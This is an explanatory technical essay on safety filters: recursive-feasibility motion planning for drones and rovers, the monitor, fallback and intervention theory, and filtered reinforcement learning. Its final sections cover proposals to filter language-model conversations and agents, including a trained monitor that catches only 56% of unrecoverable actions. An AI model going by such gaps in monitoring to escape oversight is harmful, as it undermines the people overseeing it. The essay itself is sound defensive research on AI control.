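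Their conclusion is stronger than that of Theorem 2 in two ways. The search ends after finitely many steps, whereas Theorem 2 guarantees success only in the limit, and if the planner reports failure after exhausting its options, no such sequence exists on the current map. This is possible because the map has finitely many cells, so the planner can search all of them, and because the drone can hover and retrace its path, so a route out is also a route back. The proof covers only the search over cells. Yuan and colleagues point out that the smooth trajectory the drone flies afterwards has a formal guarantee only if it stays inside the certified region. In simulation, their planner reached the goal in all 100 trials.

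### Was it the first?

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first motion planning algorithm to guarantee recursive feasibility in this sense. The earlier work most relevant to this claim is by Turchetta and colleagues, who had required a safe way back three years before.

They study finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing from a list of actions. If $S$ is the set of states the agent already knows to be safe, their algorithm, SafeMDP, may add only states in

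$$R_\epsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S)\ \cap\ R^{\text{reach}}(S)\ \cap\ \overline{R}^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S), S\big)$$

A new state must be safe according to what the agent knows about $S$, be one step away from $S$, and have a path back to $S$ through safe states. These conditions correspond closely to known free space and to the forward and backward reachable sets. Repeatedly adding states that meet these conditions gives the largest region that any algorithm could hope to explore safely. The safely explorable set plays the same role for Fridovich-Keil and Fisac. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores this region to within its accuracy after a finite number of measurements, without ever visiting an unsafe state.

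They tested SafeMDP in simulation on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave, because the sides were too steep to climb. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target.

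Turchetta and colleagues also claimed the first full exploration result for Markov decision processes with a safety constraint. They credited Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel with the idea of always being able to recover. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method had to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. Fridovich-Keil and Fisac cite Moldovan and Abbeel but not Turchetta.

Fridovich-Keil and Fisac add continuous vehicle dynamics and bounded disturbances. Their planner runs while the vehicle is moving and uses existing motion planners to connect states. The simulated rover in SafeMDP moves one square at a time in four directions and always reaches the intended square, with no momentum, turning radius or wind to account for. But SafeMDP tolerates measurement noise and finishes in finite time. Fridovich-Keil and Fisac's claim to be first is therefore defensible for motion planning with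 realistic vehicles, but Turchetta and colleagues had already combined a guaranteed way back with a proof of full exploration.

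## How the scheme fits Fisac's theory of safety filters

Fisac later helped build a general theory that covers the 2019 method and many others. In *The Safety Filter*, a review published in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* in 2024, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue that a wide range of techniques for keeping robots safe share one structure. A safety filter monitors a robot's intended actions while the robot operates and changes those that could lead to a catastrophic failure. The controller that proposes the actions, called the task policy, can then be anything, including a neural network that is still learning.

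### Monitor, fallback and intervention

The designer starts by listing the failures the robot must never reach, such as collisions. The robot must also stay out of inevitable collision states, so the theory uses safe sets. A safe set contains no failures, and some control policy can keep the robot inside it forever. The largest one is the maximal safe set, $\Omega^*$.

A filter has three parts. The fallback policy $\pi$ is a control strategy known to keep the robot safe, held in reserve. The monitor $\Delta$ scores a proposed action $u$, and the intervention scheme $\phi$ turns the proposal into the action the robot takes. For a robot with incomplete knowledge, the theory replaces the state with an information state $\eta$, which includes everything the robot knows, such as its map. Let $\Omega_\pi$ be the information states from which the fallback keeps the robot safe forever, and $\mathcal{F}_\eta$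 those in which the robot may already have failed. The monitor must satisfy

$$\Delta(\eta, u) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \eta \notin \mathcal{F}_\eta \ \text{ and }\ f_\eta(\eta, u, d) \in \Omega_\pi \ \text{ for all } d$$

where $f_\eta$ gives the next information state and $d$ is the disturbance. An action passes only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. The intervention scheme must satisfy

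$$\Delta(\eta, \pi(\eta)) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(\eta, \phi(\eta, u)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } u$$

so whenever the fallback itself passes the check, the action the robot takes passes too.

The general theorem is that if the fallback passes the check at the start, the robot never fails, whatever the task policy proposes. The reasoning resembles the induction in the 2019 paper. Every permitted action leaves the robot somewhere the fallback still works, so the robot always has a safe option, even if it never uses it.

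Read literally, the two conditions leave a small gap. The monitor isn't required to accept every safe action, so it could reject all actions, including the fallback, in a state where the fallback would work. The second condition would then put no limit on what the filter does. A filter that switches to the fallback whenever the monitor rejects a proposed action doesn't have this problem.

Hsu and colleagues also answer the objection that such theorems promise absolute safety. A guarantee rules out only certain failures, and only under stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the 2019 scheme, these include a static world, an error-free sensor and wind below a set limit. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, point out that nobody can list in advance everything that might happen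 in an open environment such as road traffic. They add that it is unclear how far safety filters help a product meet industrial safety standards.

### The 2019 scheme as a filter

The review covers the 2019 scheme in one sentence, while discussing how to compute the maximal safe set. The computation required by the standard numerical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the review puts the method's limit at about six. Some methods instead start with a small safe set and enlarge it while the robot runs. The review lists the scheme among these and describes its result as an "increasingly permissive safety filter" for unknown environments.

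It doesn't specify which part of the scheme does which job, so this mapping is an interpretation. The monitor is the check that a plan stays within the viable graph, and the fallback is the stored loop through home. The filter intervenes by issuing only plans that pass the check. If no new plan passes, the robot continues with its current one, which avoids the gap described above. The theorem's starting condition becomes the assumption that a first viable loop exists. The filter grows more permissive because the sensor reveals more free space and sampling finds more routes through space already mapped.

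Unusually for a filter, the scheme has no separate task policy to correct. The planner builds its plans from the viable graph, so they all pass. A human pilot or a learned controller could choose the destinations instead, with the graph used only to accept or refuse them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues don't try this, but their safety proof would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how destinations are chosen. Their proof that the robot eventually finds the goal might not hold, because a pilot could keep choosing the same few places and never find it.

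The scheme's FaSTrack controller, which keeps the real vehicle near its plan, is another filter at a lower level. It has to act only when the vehicle reaches the edge of the tracking error bound. The review's least-restrictive filter follows the same pattern, leaving the task policy alone until the policy's next action would take the robot out of the maximal safe set.

### Braking or going home

Corollary 1.4 of the review gives a braking filter for unmapped places. It assumes that the robot knows its own state and dynamics exactly, the world is static, and the sensor adds a region to known free space only if it really is free. Before each action, the filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a full stop within $H$ time steps without leaving known free space. If not, the robot brakes immediately. Under these assumptions, a robot that uses the filter and starts at rest in known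 free space never hits anything. As in the 2019 paper, the proof depends on known free space never shrinking.

Braking takes little computation to check because the filter simulates only one short manoeuvre. Braking also needs little room. At 1 m/s, a robot that can slow down at 1 m/s² stops in half a metre. The vehicle in the earlier worked example travels at the same speed but can't stop, so it needs 2.5 m to turn away from a wall.

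For a vehicle with no brakes, the nearest equivalent to stopping is to circle in place. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that if a robot can stay stopped in a static world, the simplest place to end a plan is any collision-free state at zero speed. Other end states depend on where the obstacles are, so a set computed for one environment may not work in another. The 2019 scheme handles this dependence by searching for loops as the map grows.

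Circling anywhere would be enough for safety. Requiring the robot to go home adds liveness, which even a robot with brakes can lose. Suppose the robot in the worked example had brakes but no reverse gear. The braking filter would let it drive into the 3-metre corridor, because it could stop at any point. At the closed end it would stop and stay safe forever, but it could never get out. The 2019 scheme would have kept it out of the corridor.

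But the scheme would keep the robot out even if the corridor were open at the far end and led to the goal. With only the braking filter, the robot would reach the goal. The scheme also takes more computation, because it has to search for return routes instead of simulating one manoeuvre.

Neither fallback is reliable among moving obstacles, and a loop needs more clear space than a stopped robot does. Kondo and colleagues discuss fleeing as an alternative, but it works only if the robot is faster than every obstacle and has open space to flee into.

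### Where the fit is loose

The review calls a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it changes an action only when that action would take the robot out of the maximal safe set. Such a filter can be designed without knowing the robot's task, and the task policy can be designed without considering safety. If $J$ measures the cost of doing the task from a starting state $x_0$, then the lowest cost any safe policy can achieve is

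$$J^*(x_0) = \min_{\pi_{\text{task}}} J(x_0, \pi_{\text{task}}) \quad \text{with} \quad u_k = \phi\big(x_k, \pi_{\text{task}}(x_k)\big)$$

The best policy acting through the filter performs as well as the best policy that handles safety by itself. Hsu and colleagues call this the separation of safety from performance.

The 2019 scheme isn't least restrictive in this sense. A perfect filter would let an aircraft into the small round chamber described earlier, because orbiting there is safe, but the scheme keeps it out. More sampling wouldn't change this, because the viable graph would only come closer to the set of states with a known way home or to the goal, which can be much smaller than the maximal safe set.

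The scheme's definition of viability also depends on the task, because a state counts as viable if the robot has a route from it to either the goal or home. That makes sense if the mission ends at the goal, for example on a runway. But if the goal is a point in the air at the closed end of a canyon, an aircraft could have a viable route to it and crash just after arriving. The home state doesn't have this problem, because the robot can keep repeating its loop through it. The filter theorem requires safety at all times, so the designer would also have to check that the robot can stay safe after it reaches the goal.

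Changing what counts as failure can improve the fit. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the general filter theorem to tasks written as logical rules about behaviour over time. It defines failure as any history after which the robot can no longer satisfy the rule. If the rule is "always keep a known safe route home or to the goal", entering the round chamber is a failure, so a filter should block it. The 2019 scheme is then a cautious approximation of the least-restrictive filter for that rule, though this doesn't solve the problem of what happens after arrival.

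The 2019 scheme keeps a robot able to return home but doesn't make it return, because the robot may keep replacing its plan before it gets there. Nothing limits how long it stays away. In *Filtering for Liveness*, van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026) design a filter that lets a system leave a chosen set but makes it come back within a time limit $T$. In their simplest example, a drone moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can determine its position only in certain stretches, separated by gaps of length $\pi$. An ordinary filter that kept it inside these stretches would trap it in the first one. With $T = \pi$, the new filter lets it cross each gap and reach its goal in the third stretch. A time limit like this would suit a drone that has to recharge.

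### Learning behind a filter

The separation of safety from performance matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), including Fisac, prove that a suitable filter does not limit how well the learner can perform in the long run, although many researchers have assumed that repeatedly overriding its actions must do so. If the learner trains with the filter on, keeps the same filter afterwards, and finds the best policy in the filtered environment, it collects as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

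The proof compares two ways of choosing an action $a$ in a state $s$. A perfect filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces all others with safe ones. Choosing freely and then filtering therefore offers the same options as choosing only from the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$:

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s, \phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big\} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big\}$$

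Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, which depends on the action taken. Since the equation holds for every bounded $V$, the two problems have the same best achievable value.

The result requires a perfect filter that does not change over time. Training must always start inside the maximal safe set, rewards must be bounded, and the environment's rules must stay the same. With the filter on, the learning algorithm must also meet its usual conditions for convergence, such as trying enough different actions. The proof relies mainly on the perfect filter, but Hsu and colleagues say that computing one is intractable for most robots of practical interest.

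Oh and colleagues therefore used approximate filters in their experiments with a simulated car on two driving tasks. One filter again depended on the vehicle being able to stop. It simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that a learned fallback could bring the car almost to a stop. There were no safety violations in five training runs on each task with this filter, and the learner scored as well as or better than learners without a filter. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than either unfiltered method.

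The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that uses the 2019 scheme as its safety filter, because the scheme blocks some safe actions and changes as the map and graph grow. The learner could lose reward permanently, for instance if the open-ended corridor were the only way to the goal.

### From vehicles to conversations

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac propose using safety filters for conversations between people and AI systems. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put the corn in a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter would look ahead and change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The chatbot's internal representation of the conversation takes the place of the robot's state, its replies are the actions, and the person's behaviour is the disturbance. They state a theorem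 of the same form as the one for robots. The paper is a research proposal, and they don't build or test such a filter.

Much of what supports the 2019 guarantee is not readily available here. Engineers can write down how an aircraft moves and how strong the wind may be, but nobody has equations for how a person behaves. Bajcsy and Fisac instead use a learned model and an assumed limit on what the person might do. They acknowledge that these approximations will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out rare disasters.

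A chatbot also lacks exact sensing, so it may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac deal with this by defining failure as any situation in which the AI system assesses that harm may have occurred. The theorem then guarantees only that the system avoids what it recognises as harm, so a person could still suffer harm that it doesn't recognise.

Conversations have no equivalent of a map that only grows, because a subject that was harmless yesterday may be painful today after something that happened in between. The general theorem doesn't require knowledge to be permanent, but when it isn't, the monitor has to predict every change that could make the fallback unsafe.

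The fallback is also harder to choose. AI systems commonly refuse when a filter detects danger, which is the equivalent of braking. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland, Fisac and colleagues argue that refusing isn't always safe. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, refusing to answer can cause a crash. They trained a small language model to act as both monitor and fallback, in simulations where it could learn from the consequences of its actions.

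In a simulated driving task that described the surroundings in text, their model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8% when it steered the car itself. GPT-5, prompted to do the same task with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. In a separate test, a monitor that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the monitor intervened, and it didn't help the car reach the goal more often.

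These results are far from a guarantee, because the filter theorem requires the monitor to block every action from which the fallback can't recover. In the driving task, the trained monitor caught only 56% of such actions. Pandya and colleagues add that their method needs simulators that report harm reliably, which aren't available for many uses of AI agents, and that each filter works for only one fixed definition of safety.
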